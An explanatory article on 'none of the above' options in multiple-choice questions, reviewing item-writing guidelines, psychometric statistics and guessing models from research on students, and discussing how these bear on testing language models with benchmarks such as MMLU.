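# "None of the above" in multiple-choice tests: what research on students says about testing language models

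## How multiple-choice questions are built and how their quality is measured

In a multiple-choice question, the test-taker reads a problem and chooses one answer from a short list. Some lists include "none of the above" or "all of the above". Teachers sometimes add "none of the above" to make guessing harder, and educational researchers have spent decades measuring whether it does and what other effects it has. Since 2022, researchers who test language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) have replaced the right answer to a question with "none of the above" to see whether the model rejects all the other answers. Students and models both tend to lose marks on such questions, for several possible reasons, some of which have little to do with knowledge.

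Telling those reasons apart depends on small details of how a question is built and scored, and test writers have names for most of these details.

### Four forms of one question

Test writers call a question an item. The text that poses the problem is the stem, the correct option is the key, and the wrong options are distractors. In medical exams, the stem is often a paragraph about a patient. *ItemSight* (Mondal, Sarangi and colleagues, 2026) lists the closing question ("What is the most likely diagnosis?") as a separate part, the lead-in.

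"What is the chemical symbol for gold?" is about as simple as an item gets. The key is Au, and the distractors are Ag, Fe and Cu, the symbols for silver, iron and copper. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, use it as an example of an item whose right answer "none of the above" can safely replace. With NOTA for "none of the above" and AOTA for "all of the above", the item can take these four forms:

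| Form | A | B | C | D | Key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Au | Ag | Fe | Cu | A |
| NOTA as distractor | Au | Ag | Fe | None of the above | A |
| NOTA as key | Ag | Fe | Cu | None of the above | D |
| With AOTA | Au | Ag | Fe | All of the above | A |

When NOTA is the key, the stem and the three distractors are the same as in the ordinary form, so any change in the score must come from replacing the correct answer with NOTA. When NOTA replaces a distractor, a change in the score is harder to interpret. In this example NOTA replaces Cu, and if Cu used to draw many wrong answers, the item gets easier for a reason unrelated to NOTA. Tam and colleagues choose at random which distractor to replace. A test writer could instead add NOTA as a fifth option, which keeps all the distractors but lowers the chance of a correct random guess from one in four to one in five.

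Unlike NOTA, AOTA cannot replace the correct option. If it replaces Au, all four options are false, so Tam and colleagues only add it as an extra, wrong option. To make AOTA the key, the writer needs a different stem that every listed option satisfies, such as "Which of these elements is a metal?" followed by gold, silver and iron. A student who is sure of gold and silver can then choose AOTA without knowing anything about iron.

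### One correct answer, or only a best one

The gold item is a single-correct item, because every distractor is plainly false. Many exam questions are instead single-best items, whose distractors need only be worse than the key. NBME's *Item-Writing Guide* (2021), a manual from the organisation that develops items for the US medical licensing exams, gives an example about a 32-year-old man whose limbs have been getting weaker for four days, following a respiratory infection. The key is Guillain-Barré syndrome. The guide places all five options on a line from least to most likely, with poliomyelitis last and Guillain-Barré far ahead of polymyositis, the second most likely. Experts would grant that each of the four distractors is somewhat likely.

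When the key is removed from a single-best-answer question, a reasonable person can defend choosing the next-best option. Tam and colleagues found an example in MMLU, a widely used set of 14,042 four-option questions for testing language models. The stem asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed far enough to have the basic structure of its kind. The options are zygote, blastocyst, embryo and fetus, and the key is fetus. If NOTA replaces "fetus", then "embryo", the stage just before, becomes a tempting answer. A strict marker can insist that NOTA is right because an embryo is not a fetus. But a student may pick "embryo" because they read the stem as asking for the closest term, so that choice is weak evidence that they don't know embryology.

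Options that form a sequence cause the same trouble. If a question asks which gauge of cannula suits a patient and the right gauge is missing, a neighbouring size looks like the answer. Tam and colleagues therefore restrict the swap to questions that have one exact answer and whose options don't form a sequence.

NOTA can also cause problems in a single-best item when the key is still on the list. As NBME points out, the test-taker then has to compare the key with every answer the writer left out, and a well-informed student may think of a better one, choose NOTA and lose the mark. So a drop in scores after NOTA is introduced, whether or not the key stays on the list, is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the items were single-best.

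### Difficulty, discrimination and reliability

Item difficulty, written *p*, is the share of test-takers who answer the item correctly. If 148 of 200 students get it right, *p* is 0.74. Despite the name, a high *p* means an easy item. This *p* is unrelated to the *p*-value in significance tests.

Item discrimination, *D*, measures how much better strong test-takers do on the item than weak ones. Rank everybody by total score and take the top 27% and the bottom 27%. Count the correct answers in the upper group (*U*) and in the lower group (*L*), then divide the difference by *N*, the number of people in one group:

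$$D = \frac{U - L}{N}$$

Damor, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested 100 dental interns for *A Psychometric Comparison of Faculty-Authored and Large Language Model-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* and compared the 27 highest scorers with the 27 lowest. If 24 of the top group and 12 of the bottom group answer an item correctly, *D* is (24 − 12)/27, or 0.44. *D* ranges from −1 to 1, and Damor and colleagues count 0.40 and above as excellent and anything under 0.20 as poor. One changed answer shifts *D* more when the groups are small, by 0.125 in groups of eight.

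The 27% figure comes from T. L. Kelley's work in the 1930s on which extreme groups give the most precise estimate. Feldt (1963), in *Note on use of extreme criterion groups in item discrimination analysis*, showed that 27% is the best choice only when the item has almost no correlation with the overall criterion. At a correlation of 0.4, groups of 20% do better. But the loss from using 27% is small, and Feldt recommended no change in practice.

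Instead of comparing two groups, many testing offices correlate success on the item with total score, and often call the result a "discrimination index" too. The two statistics can have similar values. In one of NBME's worked examples, 90% of the top quarter and 60% of the bottom quarter chose the key, a difference of 0.30, while the printed index, a correlation, is 0.33. Because the statistics are different, anyone comparing values across studies has to check which one each study used.

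A negative value usually means something is wrong with the item. NBME shows an item on which 2% of test-takers chose B, the recorded key, while 91% of the top group chose C. Somebody almost certainly typed the wrong letter into the answer key. With C as the key, *p* rises from 0.02 to 0.76 and the index becomes positive.

The guide also describes two items with the same *p* (0.34) and discrimination index (0.30) but different patterns of errors. On the first, half of the top group chose the key and another 44% chose option A, which suggests that A may also be correct. On the second, the top group's errors were spread over three distractors, as expected if students were guessing. A single-best item with NOTA in place of its key should resemble the first item, because most good students who miss NOTA will choose the same next-best option. Checking this requires the number of students who chose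 each option, which many studies don't report.

Reliability describes the whole test. The usual coefficient for items marked right or wrong is KR-20, which takes its name from Kuder and Richardson (1937), in *The theory of the estimation of test reliability*. For a test of *m* items,

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{m}{m-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(1-p_i)}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the difficulty of item *i* and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the total scores. The term $p_i(1-p_i)$ is the variance of a single right-or-wrong item. If success on one item tells you nothing about success on another, the variance of the totals is just the sum of the item variances, the fraction equals 1 and KR-20 is zero. If the same people keep getting things right, the totals spread out and the coefficient rises towards 1.

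A small example shows this. Five students take four items with *p* values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The item variances are 0.16, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16, which sum to 0.80. Suppose the best student gets everything right, the next misses only the hardest item, and so on down to a student who gets nothing right. The totals are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, with a variance of 2, so KR-20 is 4/3 × (1 − 0.80/2) = 0.80. If the *p* values stay the same but different students get the items right, the totals could instead be 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. Their variance is 0.80 and KR-20 is zero. Each item is as hard as before, but on average a right answer to one no longer predicts a right answer to another.

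The University of Washington's *Understanding Item Analyses*, a guide for instructors, rates a reliability of 0.90 or above as excellent and 0.70 to 0.80 as good for a classroom test. Other things being equal, longer tests have higher reliability. The guide warns that all of these statistics depend on who took the test. For language models, that means they depend on which models the researchers happened to run. The guide also warns that the statistics measure consistency, not validity. A chemistry test that consistently favored fast readers could have a KR-20 of 0.9 without being a valid measure of chemistry knowledge.

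### The guessing floor

A test-taker who picks at random among *k* options is right 1/*k* of the time, which is 25% with four options and 10% with the ten options of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A *p* of 0.30 on a four-option item is therefore close to what random guessing would produce. The usual advice for separating strong from weak test-takers is to aim for a *p* a little above the midpoint between the chance rate and a perfect score. With four options, that midpoint is 0.625. The University of Texas at Austin's *Interpreting Test Results* lists 0.62 as ideal and the University of Washington lists 0.74, so the advice is only a rule of thumb.

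The 1/*k* rule assumes that a guesser is equally likely to choose any option, but people and models may treat NOTA differently from the others. Suppose a guesser knows none of the answers, never chooses NOTA, and picks at random among the other options. On four-option items where NOTA is a distractor, this guesser would average 33% rather than 25%, an effect that Tam and colleagues suspected in one of the models they trained. On items where NOTA is the key, the same guesser would score zero. A guesser who always chooses NOTA would score zero on the first kind of item and 100% on the second. On a test with equal numbers of each, the guesser who avoids NOTA would average about 17%, and the one who always chooses it would score 50%.

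### How a language model takes the test

Researchers give the model the item as plain text, with an instruction, the stem and the lettered options. To get an answer without written reasoning, they either tell the model to return only the letter, as in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), or take the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability as the next piece of text. To get reasoning first, they ask the model to think step by step and put its choice on the last line, as Tam and colleagues did.

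Scoring a model's reply by its first letter can record an answer the model did not give. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", which this method would score as A.

### Verifying options and pattern-matching

A test-taker can arrive at Au in two ways. One is verifying, which means judging each option against what they know: Ag is silver, Fe is iron, Cu is copper, and Au is gold. The other is pattern-matching, which means choosing the option most strongly associated with the question, whether or not it is true. This also works here because "gold" and "Au" often appear together. On the ordinary form of the question, both methods lead to the same answer and earn the same mark. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025)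 argues that the multiple-choice format tests whether a model can tell a right answer from a few wrong ones, which can be easier than producing the answer.

Once Au is removed, someone who verifies finds three false options and chooses NOTA, so their accuracy should stay near what it was on the ordinary item. Someone who pattern-matches moves to the next-strongest association, perhaps Ag, because gold and silver so often appear together. Their accuracy should fall sharply, quite possibly below 25%, with their invalid choices (listed options chosen when none is correct) concentrated on the most tempting distractor.

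Some test-takers work out the answer before they look at the options. If the question is "What is 2 + 2?" and the options are 3, 5, 6 and "none of the above" (NOTA), they compute 4, don't find it and choose NOTA. This counts as verifying because they check every option against something they know. Tam and colleagues suggest this is why models' scores drop less in mathematics than in subjects like business ethics when the right answer is missing from the options.

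When "none of the above" (NOTA) is the correct answer, a student can also earn the mark through faulty reasoning. A student who adds 2 and 2 and gets 7 will not find 7 among the options, and so chooses NOTA and gets the mark. Language models do this too. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) examined outputs with a fault in the reasoning, the final choice or both. In around 11% of GPT-4o's faulty outputs on multiple-choice questions, the model had correctly chosen "Something else" after wrong reasoning. A student can also reason soundly and earn the mark without the knowledge the item was meant to test. For example, a student who recognises the symbols for silver, iron and copper can reject all three without having learned the symbol for gold.

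A wrong choice is no easier to interpret than a correct one, because someone who believes that Ag stands for gold will choose Ag even after checking every option carefully.

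## Item-writing rules and the reviews behind them

Teachers who avoid "none of the above" (NOTA) usually learned to do so from a textbook or a university handout, and for a long time their writers had little research to rely on. According to *Advances in Item Design*, a short article from 1990, most knowledge of item writing came from personal experience or mentors, and the profession put more effort into analysing answers than into how it obtained them. Reviewers have since compared the advice with the research, and their rule on NOTA became less strict and then stricter again.

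### Textbook opinion and research reviews

Thomas Haladyna and Steven Downing, two American testing researchers, set the pattern for later reviews with two papers in 1989. The first condensed the advice in 46 textbooks into 43 rules. Nova Southeastern University's *Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines/Rules/Suggestions/Advice As Derived from 46 Authoritative Textbooks* reprints some of them. One rule is to avoid "complex" items, whose options are combinations such as "A and D", and it lists "all of the above" and "none of the above" as further examples. This first paper records opinion, since a rule got onto the list because textbook authors repeated it, and forty authors who repeat a rule may all have taken it from the same older book.

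In the second paper, Haladyna and Downing compared the rules with 96 theoretical and empirical studies. They found no research on nearly half of the rules. From the studies of NOTA, they concluded that it made items harder and less discriminating, lowered reliability, and weakened the agreement between test scores and outside measures of the same ability. They saw no offsetting benefit, so the evidence on NOTA agreed with the textbooks' advice.

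By 2002 the case against NOTA was less clear. In *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment*, Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez (2002) checked a shorter list of 31 guidelines against 27 textbooks and against 27 studies and reviews from 1990 onwards. They advised writers to avoid AOTA but accepted NOTA if it was used carefully. The textbooks were too divided to settle the NOTA rule, since only 13 of the 27 (48%) advised against it.

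The softer wording didn't last. Rodriguez (2016), in *Selected response item development*, again told writers to avoid NOTA, while conceding that the science of item writing lags behind the science of scoring. Haladyna (2022), in *Creating multiple-choice items for testing student learning*, advises against NOTA, "all of the above" and "I don't know". New data can explain only a little of this change. Atalmış and Kingston (2017), in *Three, four, and none of the above options in multiple-choice items*, review the research on how NOTA affects item statistics, and only one of the studies they cite there, a 2014 experiment by DiBattista and colleagues, came out after the 2002 guidelines.

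Haladyna's stated reason in 2022 is that such options give clues to clever students, but that depends on how the teacher uses them. If a teacher prints NOTA only when it is correct, or only to fill a gap, students will notice. In an experiment reported in Little's *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?* (2023), one participant said they chose NOTA when unsure because teachers sometimes print it only when it is the answer. A writer can remove this clue by making NOTA correct about as often as any other option. Little added questions so that NOTA was correct 20% of the time on five-option items. Haladyna's article also recommends a format that seems to conflict with the rule. Its example is a question about cheap travel with the options a car, a bus, "Both A and B" and "Neither A nor B". Because only two answers come before them, the last two options are equivalent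 to AOTA and NOTA.

Andrew Butler's 2018 review, written at Washington University in St. Louis, gives the same advice but bases it more on memory research than on a count of textbooks. Butler asked which kinds of question help students learn as well as measure what they know. The university's *For better multiple-choice tests, avoid tricky questions, study finds* explains that a student who correctly chooses NOTA may never have had to recall the right answer, and has just read several wrong ones. That reason applies only when NOTA is the key, but the advice also covers NOTA as a distractor. In earlier memory experiments that Little summarises, NOTA hurt performance only when it was correct. A teacher can't use NOTA only as a distractor, though, because students would soon learn to ignore it.

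Butler's concern mostly doesn't apply to testing language models. A benchmark run doesn't change the model's weights, so the model won't retain the wrong options afterwards.

The case against AOTA is simpler. It helps students who have only partial knowledge. In the metals question, being sure of gold and silver was enough to answer correctly. Knowing that an option is false helps too. If an item has three ordinary options and AOTA, a student who knows that one of the three is false can also rule out AOTA, which leaves two options and a 50% chance of guessing right. On an ordinary four-option item, the same knowledge would leave three options and a 33% chance. Butler adds that AOTA shows students a lot of correct information, but that an obvious answer spares them the effort of recalling it.

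These rules often reach teachers without the reasons behind them. According to Atalmış and Kingston, Frey and colleagues examined 20 well-known assessment textbooks in 2005 and found that 75% had a rule about NOTA, while 30% had a rule about the number of options. In medical education, reviewers of exams count violations of the rules as "flaws". *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* lists NOTA, along with awkward grammar and misleading information in the stem, among the flaws that can stop a well-prepared student from showing mastery, which is a much harsher judgement than "use carefully".

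### What the pooled studies found

A meta-analysis puts the results of separate studies on a common scale and averages them, which can reveal an effect too small to detect in any one study. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Item Discrimination and Difficulty in Multiple-Choice Items* (Knowles and Welch, 1992) combined about a dozen studies of NOTA's effect on difficulty and a smaller number on its effect on discrimination. According to Atalmış and Kingston, scores were 1.00 point lower with NOTA, but neither this difference nor the change in discrimination was statistically significant.

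That one point is hard to interpret because its size depends on the length of the test. On a 20-item test marked out of 20, it would mean a drop of 0.05 in average *p*, which a teacher would notice, and on a 100-item test it would mean 0.01. A non-significant result from a dozen studies is also compatible with a real but modest effect.

In 1997, Rodriguez presented a broader meta-analysis of item formats, including NOTA, at a conference. It found that *p* was a few percentage points lower for NOTA items than for ordinary items, with little or no change in discrimination or reliability. The individual studies that Atalmış and Kingston list fit this pattern. Five found that NOTA made items significantly harder. Most found no difference in discrimination, though Rich and Johanson (1990) found that NOTA items discriminated better. Only two reported reliability, and neither found a significant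 change. These results support Haladyna and Downing's 1989 criticism of NOTA on difficulty, but give little support to their criticisms on discrimination and reliability.

Both meta-analyses are usually quoted as a single average for all NOTA items, whether NOTA was the key or a distractor. That average may not describe either kind of item. Suppose *p* falls by 0.15 when NOTA is the key and doesn't fall when NOTA is a distractor. If NOTA is correct on one item in five, the average fall is 0.03, which would suggest that NOTA hardly matters. DiBattista and colleagues (2014) found a similar split, with a significant increase in difficulty only when NOTA was the key. Quoting only the combined average leaves a serious gap for research on language models, where researchers mostly want to know what happens when the right answer is missing.

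The studies also differed in which distractor NOTA replaced. Tollefson (1987) replaced the one that students chose most often, and Crehan and colleagues (1993) replaced the one they chose least often. Removing a popular distractor makes an item easier by itself, so the two procedures can give different results even if students respond to NOTA in the same way.

### Being right about NOTA without knowing the answer

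Leon Gross thought that statistics of this sort could not settle the question. In *Logical Versus Empirical Guidelines for Writing Test Items* (1994), he argued that an item has to separate people who know the answer from people who are misinformed. He said that an item with NOTA as the key fails at this by design, because a student who thinks that 2 + 2 is 7 still gets the mark if 7 is not one of the options.

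Item statistics can easily fail to show that students reached NOTA through a false belief. For example, an upper and a lower group might have 27 students each. In the upper group, 24 know the answer and one holds a false belief that leads to NOTA. In the lower group, nine know the answer and six hold such a belief. With NOTA as key, 25 and 15 students earn the mark, so *D* is 10/27, or 0.37. That is a respectable value, and it gives no sign that six of the lower group's 15 marks came from mistakes. If the right answer had been on the list and all the misinformed students had missed it, *D* would have been 15/27, or 0.56. The problem therefore lowers *D*, but only a researcher who has tried both forms of the item can see the difference.

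Robert Frary had already analysed 20 college-level tests in *The None-of-the-Above Option* (1991). In Little's summary, he found that the average NOTA item was slightly harder than the average item without NOTA and discriminated about equally well. Frary concluded that teachers should be cautious with NOTA but need not give it up. If misinformed students were regularly gaining undeserved marks, NOTA items should discriminate worse, and overall they did not. This is decent evidence against the claim that the problem is common, but weaker evidence against Gross's objection to NOTA as key, because the average also includes items where NOTA is a distractor and this kind of undeserved mark can't occur.

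Accounts differ on what Frary compared. Little describes a comparison of average items, whereas Atalmış and Kingston cite the study as an example of replacing a random distractor with NOTA. If the NOTA items were different questions from the others, teachers may have used NOTA on topics that were harder anyway.

Part of the objection also applies to ordinary items. Elimination will lead a student to Au on the ordinary form of the gold question too. What NOTA adds is a reward for false beliefs. On the ordinary form, a student who is convinced that the symbol for gold is "Go" finds no such option and has to think again or guess. With NOTA as key, the same student is confidently right. (García-Pérez has defended NOTA with a mathematical model of how students answer, which a later section takes up.)

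Frary and others also thought the extra difficulty could be useful on tests that would otherwise be too easy. Downing, and later DiBattista and colleagues, replied that the added difficulty is artificial because it is unrelated to what students know about the subject. If students miss a NOTA item because they are reluctant to choose NOTA, the lower *p* brings the item closer to the recommended range but doesn't make it a better measure of what they know.

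A separate argument against NOTA is that, in single-best items, students have to compare the options with answers the writer left out. NBME and *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* both warn about this. Frary's results don't address it, because they are averaged over 20 tests and don't show which items were single-best. But the argument only supports avoiding NOTA in single-best items. The University of Minnesota's *How to Write Test Questions* likewise rules out NOTA only for best-answer questions, although it tells teachers not to use AOTA at all.

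### Filler and calculation problems

The remaining complaint is that item writers use NOTA as filler. Writing plausible distractors takes time and some knowledge of the mistakes students make, and a writer who has run out of ideas can use "none of the above" as option D. Haladyna would rather the writer stop at three options, since students seldom choose a fourth or fifth.

Atalmış and Kingston see the saving in effort as a reason to consider NOTA, at least in mathematics. In their example, students add 1/3 and 3/4. The key is 13/12, and the distractor 4/7 catches students who add the numerators and the denominators separately. A teacher can think of one or two errors like this, but students make many others. A student who gets 5/12 and doesn't see it on the list knows to try again, but if NOTA is there as a distractor, a student who trusts the 5/12 chooses it and loses the mark. NOTA can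 therefore catch any error that the writer didn't foresee, which most filler distractors can't.

Calculation problems also avoid the objection about single-best items, because 13/12 is the sum and no other option is nearly right. However, Gross's objection applies most strongly to them. If the writer removes 13/12 and makes NOTA the key, the student with 5/12 gets the mark, and so does anyone else whose error the writer did not list. When NOTA is a distractor, it catches those same unlisted errors. A teacher who uses it both ways, as the problem of clues requires, will catch such errors on some items and reward them on others.

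### How the rules reach benchmark makers

People who build tests for language models now often have another model write the questions, and they put the item-writing rules in its prompt. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, November 2026) presents a Korean benchmark built this way. The researchers wanted to tell whether a model answers wrongly because it lacks a piece of knowledge or because it misapplies knowledge it has. They had GPT-5.5 write new questions from existing exam questions, so that the new ones need the same knowledge but make it harder to apply.

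Their prompt includes five rules for the options. Each option must be a definite claim, and exactly one may be defensible. The second rule excludes AOTA as the key, since every other option would then be true too. Each wrong option must be one that someone would choose after making a specific mistake the generator can name, and the prompt forbids catch-all options such as "cannot be determined" or "none applies". The options must match in length, grammar and detail. Nobody should be able to find the key without making the judgment the question is about.

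The ban on catch-alls follows from the benchmark's purpose. One question describes a laboratory procedure for recovering traces of fuel from fire debris and offers four recovery methods as options. The correct answer is adsorption, in which charcoal captures the vapour. A Korean model, A.X K1, chose the headspace method, because the charcoal hung in the empty space above the sample. When Kim and colleagues gave it definitions of all four methods, it switched to solvent extraction, which a later step of the procedure resembles. Each wrong choice points to a particular confusion, but many different mistakes could have led the model to choose "none applies".

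In an audit by a second GPT-5.5 run, 17.3% of the 1,964 questions that GPT-5.5 had drafted broke this rule, which requires each distractor to come from one identifiable error. One round of revision fixed 90% of these failures but introduced the same fault into 151 other drafts. After further checks, including some by human annotators, 287 questions remained.

Tam and colleagues, who replaced the right answer with NOTA (see the previous section), use the option that KLEAR forbids. They test whether a model will reject every listed answer, so the list must include an option for doing that. The swap would work poorly on KLEAR's harder questions, 209 of the 287, because the prompt for these requires two or more rules to compete over one case, with facts of similar weight on each side. If NOTA replaced adsorption in the fire-debris question, the headspace method would be a defensible answer.

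## Mathematical models of a question with a none-of-the-above option

NOTA usually makes items harder, but this finding does not explain why students lose marks. A mathematical model predicts scores from assumptions about what students know and how they guess. If real scores differ from the predictions, at least one assumption is wrong.

### Students who either know the answer or guess

The simplest model has two kinds of student. A share *k* know the answer and choose it, and the rest guess at random. On an ordinary four-option item a quarter of the guessers are lucky, so

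$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

If 60% of students know the answer, *p* is 0.60 + 0.10, or 0.70.

Testing researchers have long used this assumption to correct scores for guessing. Frary (1988) explains in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* that a blind guesser on four-option items gets about three wrong for every one right. The correction, known as formula scoring, therefore subtracts a third of a point for each wrong answer, and the average score after the correction is *k*.

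The assumption is crude, but it can fit real answers fairly well. In *The Effect of the Number of Distractors*, Jonsdottir, Jonmundsson and colleagues gave 271 statistics students at the University of Iceland items with between one and seven distractors. They estimated that 17.3% of the students were guessing. With that figure, the model predicts that *p* falls from 0.91 with one distractor to 0.85 with seven. The estimates from the students' answers fell from 0.91 to 0.83.

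When NOTA replaces the key, the model needs two more quantities. Let *v* be the chance that a student who would have chosen the right answer on the ordinary form now rejects every listed option and chooses NOTA. Let *g* be the chance that a guesser chooses NOTA. Then

$$p_{\text{NOTA}} = kv + (1-k)g$$

If *v* = 1 and *g* = 1/4, the swap leaves the difficulty unchanged. In this model, a drop in correct answers means that some students who know the answer fail to reject the other options, that guessers avoid NOTA, or both.

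Tam and colleagues cite two mean scores from the 2014 experiment by DiBattista and colleagues, 0.614 on ordinary items and 0.418 when NOTA was the correct answer. If the items had four options, the share of students who knew the answer, *k*, is (0.614 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.49. The share of those students who chose NOTA when it was correct, *v*, depends on how often guessers chose it. If guessers chose NOTA a quarter of the time, they contributed about 0.13 to the second mean. The other 0.29 came from students who knew the answer, so *v* is about 0.60. If guessers never chose NOTA, the whole 0.418 came from students who knew the answer, and *v* is about 0.86.

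Tam and colleagues give the means without the number of options, and that number matters a good deal:

| Options per item | *k* | *v* if guessers choose NOTA at the chance rate | *v* if guessers never choose NOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

With three options, guessers who avoid NOTA could account for almost the whole drop. With four or five, they could not, so some students who knew the answer must also have got the question wrong. *g* can also exceed the chance rate. On four-option items, *v* would be only 0.33 if guessers chose NOTA half the time.

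The NOTA score alone can't determine both *v* and *g*, because it gives only one equation for the two unknowns. Every pair of values that satisfies 0.49*v* + 0.51*g* = 0.418 fits the four-option case equally well, and testing more students would only make the 0.418 more precise. Formula scoring doesn't help, because it assumes that *v* is 1 and *g* is 1/4. Applied to the NOTA items, it would estimate the share of students who know the answer at 0.22, less than half its estimate for the same material in the ordinary form.

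A second measurement can separate the two. Pachai, in *Evaluating the use of 'none of the above' in multiple choice testing*, suggests having students who choose NOTA write down the right answer. If *g* were 1/4 in the four-option case, about 69% of those students should be able to write it, and if *g* were zero, all of them should. But a student who rejected all three distractors for good reasons and couldn't recall the answer would look like a guesser, so this measure would underestimate *v*.

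### Discrimination and reliability

Comparing strong students with weak ones is another way to get the missing equation. Rearranging the NOTA formula gives

$$p_{\text{NOTA}} = g + (v-g)k$$

so each extra point of *k* raises the score by *v* − *g*. On an ordinary four-option item it raises the score by 3/4. An item with NOTA as the key should therefore discriminate worse than the ordinary form when *v* − *g* is below 0.75, and better when it is above.

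Suppose 70% of the upper group and 30% of the lower group know the answer. On the ordinary form, the two groups score 0.775 and 0.475, so *D* is 0.30. Under the first explanation of the four-option means, *v* is 0.60 and *g* is 0.25, and *D* falls to 0.14. Under the second, *v* is 0.86 and *g* is zero, and *D* rises slightly to 0.34. The average score can be 0.418 under either explanation, even though the item separates the groups much less well than the original under the first and slightly better under the second.

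Reliability follows the same pattern. For example, a test might have 40 equally hard items, with students knowing 49% of the answers on average and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between students. Its reliability (KR-20) would be 0.81 in the ordinary form. If NOTA were the correct answer to every item, KR-20 would be 0.45 under the first explanation and 0.85 under the second.

If *D* stayed the same while the mean fell from 0.614 to 0.418, *v* would be about 0.80 and *g* about 0.05, so both explanations would be partly right. This calculation assumes that *v* is the same for strong and weak students, which is doubtful. Strong students probably know more about both the answer and the distractors, and if their *v* is higher, *D* need not fall even when guessers are fully willing to choose NOTA.

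Most studies also calculate discrimination against the total score on a test that mixes NOTA items with ordinary ones. *Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative*, a preprint on idealised tests, shows that ordinary items on such a test discriminate better than NOTA items unless the ordinary items are in the minority. This is probably because the total score mostly reflects what the majority of the items require, so items in the minority format correlate with it less. The preprint attributes the conflicting findings on discrimination to this effect. That is plausible, since two experimenters could use identical NOTA items and disagree about their quality because they mixed them with different numbers of ordinary items.

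### Students who know something about each option

Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, wrote that the know-or-guess assumption is usually "totally implausible". A student who has never learned the symbol for gold may still know that Fe is iron, and so guess among three options instead of four. Another student may recognise Au on sight but be unable to recall it when it isn't among the options.

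Finite-state theory, which the Spanish psychologist Miguel García-Pérez developed in the late 1980s, allows for both. In the version in *La corrección del azar en pruebas objetivas* (1989), students respond to each option independently, so they may know about some options and not others. *Psychometric properties of finite-state scores versus number-correct and formula scores* (García-Pérez and Frary, 1989) used simulated students to test a scoring method based on the theory. The method is meant to estimate the proportion of options a student could classify as correct or incorrect before seeing them together. Its estimates were accurate, and almost as accurate when the simulated students answered by a process unrelated to the theory.

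The theory's central assumption is enough to predict how NOTA should affect difficulty. Let *c* be the chance that a student can classify any given option. A student who recognises an option as correct chooses it. Otherwise, they reject the options they know to be wrong and guess among the rest with equal probability. NOTA has no content to recognise, so it remains a possible guess until the student recognises the key or rejects every other option.

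Take a student with *c* = 0.5 and a four-option item with NOTA as the key. The student rejects all three distractors one time in eight and is then certain of NOTA. Three times in eight, one distractor survives, and the student picks NOTA with a chance of 1/2. Three times in eight, two survive, and the chance is 1/3. One time in eight, the student can reject nothing, and the chance is 1/4. The average is 0.47. For any *c*, it is

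$$A = \frac{1 + c + c^2 + c^3}{4}$$

On the ordinary form, the student recognises the key with probability *c*. If that fails, they are left to eliminate and guess exactly as before, so

$$p = c + (1-c)A$$

The gap between the two forms is *c*(1 − *A*). It comes from students who would have recognised the key but would not have reached the right option through elimination and luck. The same reasoning applies when NOTA replaces a distractor, where a student who has rejected both remaining distractors must still choose between the key and NOTA.

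| *c* | Ordinary | NOTA as distractor | NOTA as key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| 0.7 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

In this model, adding a none-of-the-above (NOTA) option makes a question harder whether or not NOTA is the correct answer, but accuracy drops much more when it is. Test-takers in the model have no aversion to NOTA and use everything they know.

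The model also accounts for the student means. A score of 0.614 on ordinary four-option items corresponds to a *c* of about 0.37, which gives a predicted score of 0.39 when NOTA is the key. The actual score was 0.418, so real students lost slightly less than the model predicts for students with patchy knowledge and no reluctance to choose NOTA. The agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests another explanation for the simpler model's *v* of 0.60. Students may have recognised the key when it was listed but, without it, known too little about the distractors to reject them all. The value need not mean that four in ten students who knew the answer refused to act on what they knew.

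*The Nedelsky Model for Multiple Choice Items* (Bechger, Verstralen and colleagues, 2003) analyses a model in which students cross out the answers they recognise as wrong and guess at random among the rest. On an ordinary item, such a student succeeds with some probability *A*, because the key is among the options they can't cross out. If NOTA replaces the key and the student treats it like any other remaining option, the probability is still *A*. The size of any drop in scores after the swap therefore depends on how heavily test-takers relied on recognising the key.

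*Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative* also concludes that both NOTA formats are harder than ordinary items with the same content. It predicts an "apparent selection effect" that offsets part of the added difficulty when NOTA is the key, because guesses then land on the right option. Elimination would produce such an effect, because students who cross out distractors guess among fewer options, and NOTA is always one of them. At *c* = 0.5, students who can't reject every other option choose NOTA 39% of the time. A researcher who expected 25% might conclude that students are drawn to NOTA, when they are only guessing among the remaining options.

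### The case in favour of NOTA

*In defence of 'none of the above'* (García-Pérez, 1993) contradicts most item-writing guides. According to Jonsdottir and colleagues, it shows that "none of the above" and "all of the above" can be beneficial, and argues that items with these options are better than conventional ones for estimating ability accurately.

The table of predicted scores suggests one way this could be true. Ordinary items hardly separate students who know a lot from students who know nearly everything. As *c* goes from 0.7 to 0.9, the ordinary score rises by 0.10, while the score with NOTA as the key rises by 0.23. Ordinary items separate weak students better, since between 0.1 and 0.3 the ordinary score rises by 0.20 and the NOTA score by only 0.08. Above a *c* of roughly 0.6, NOTA as the key separates students better, because they can no longer answer by recognising one correct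 option.

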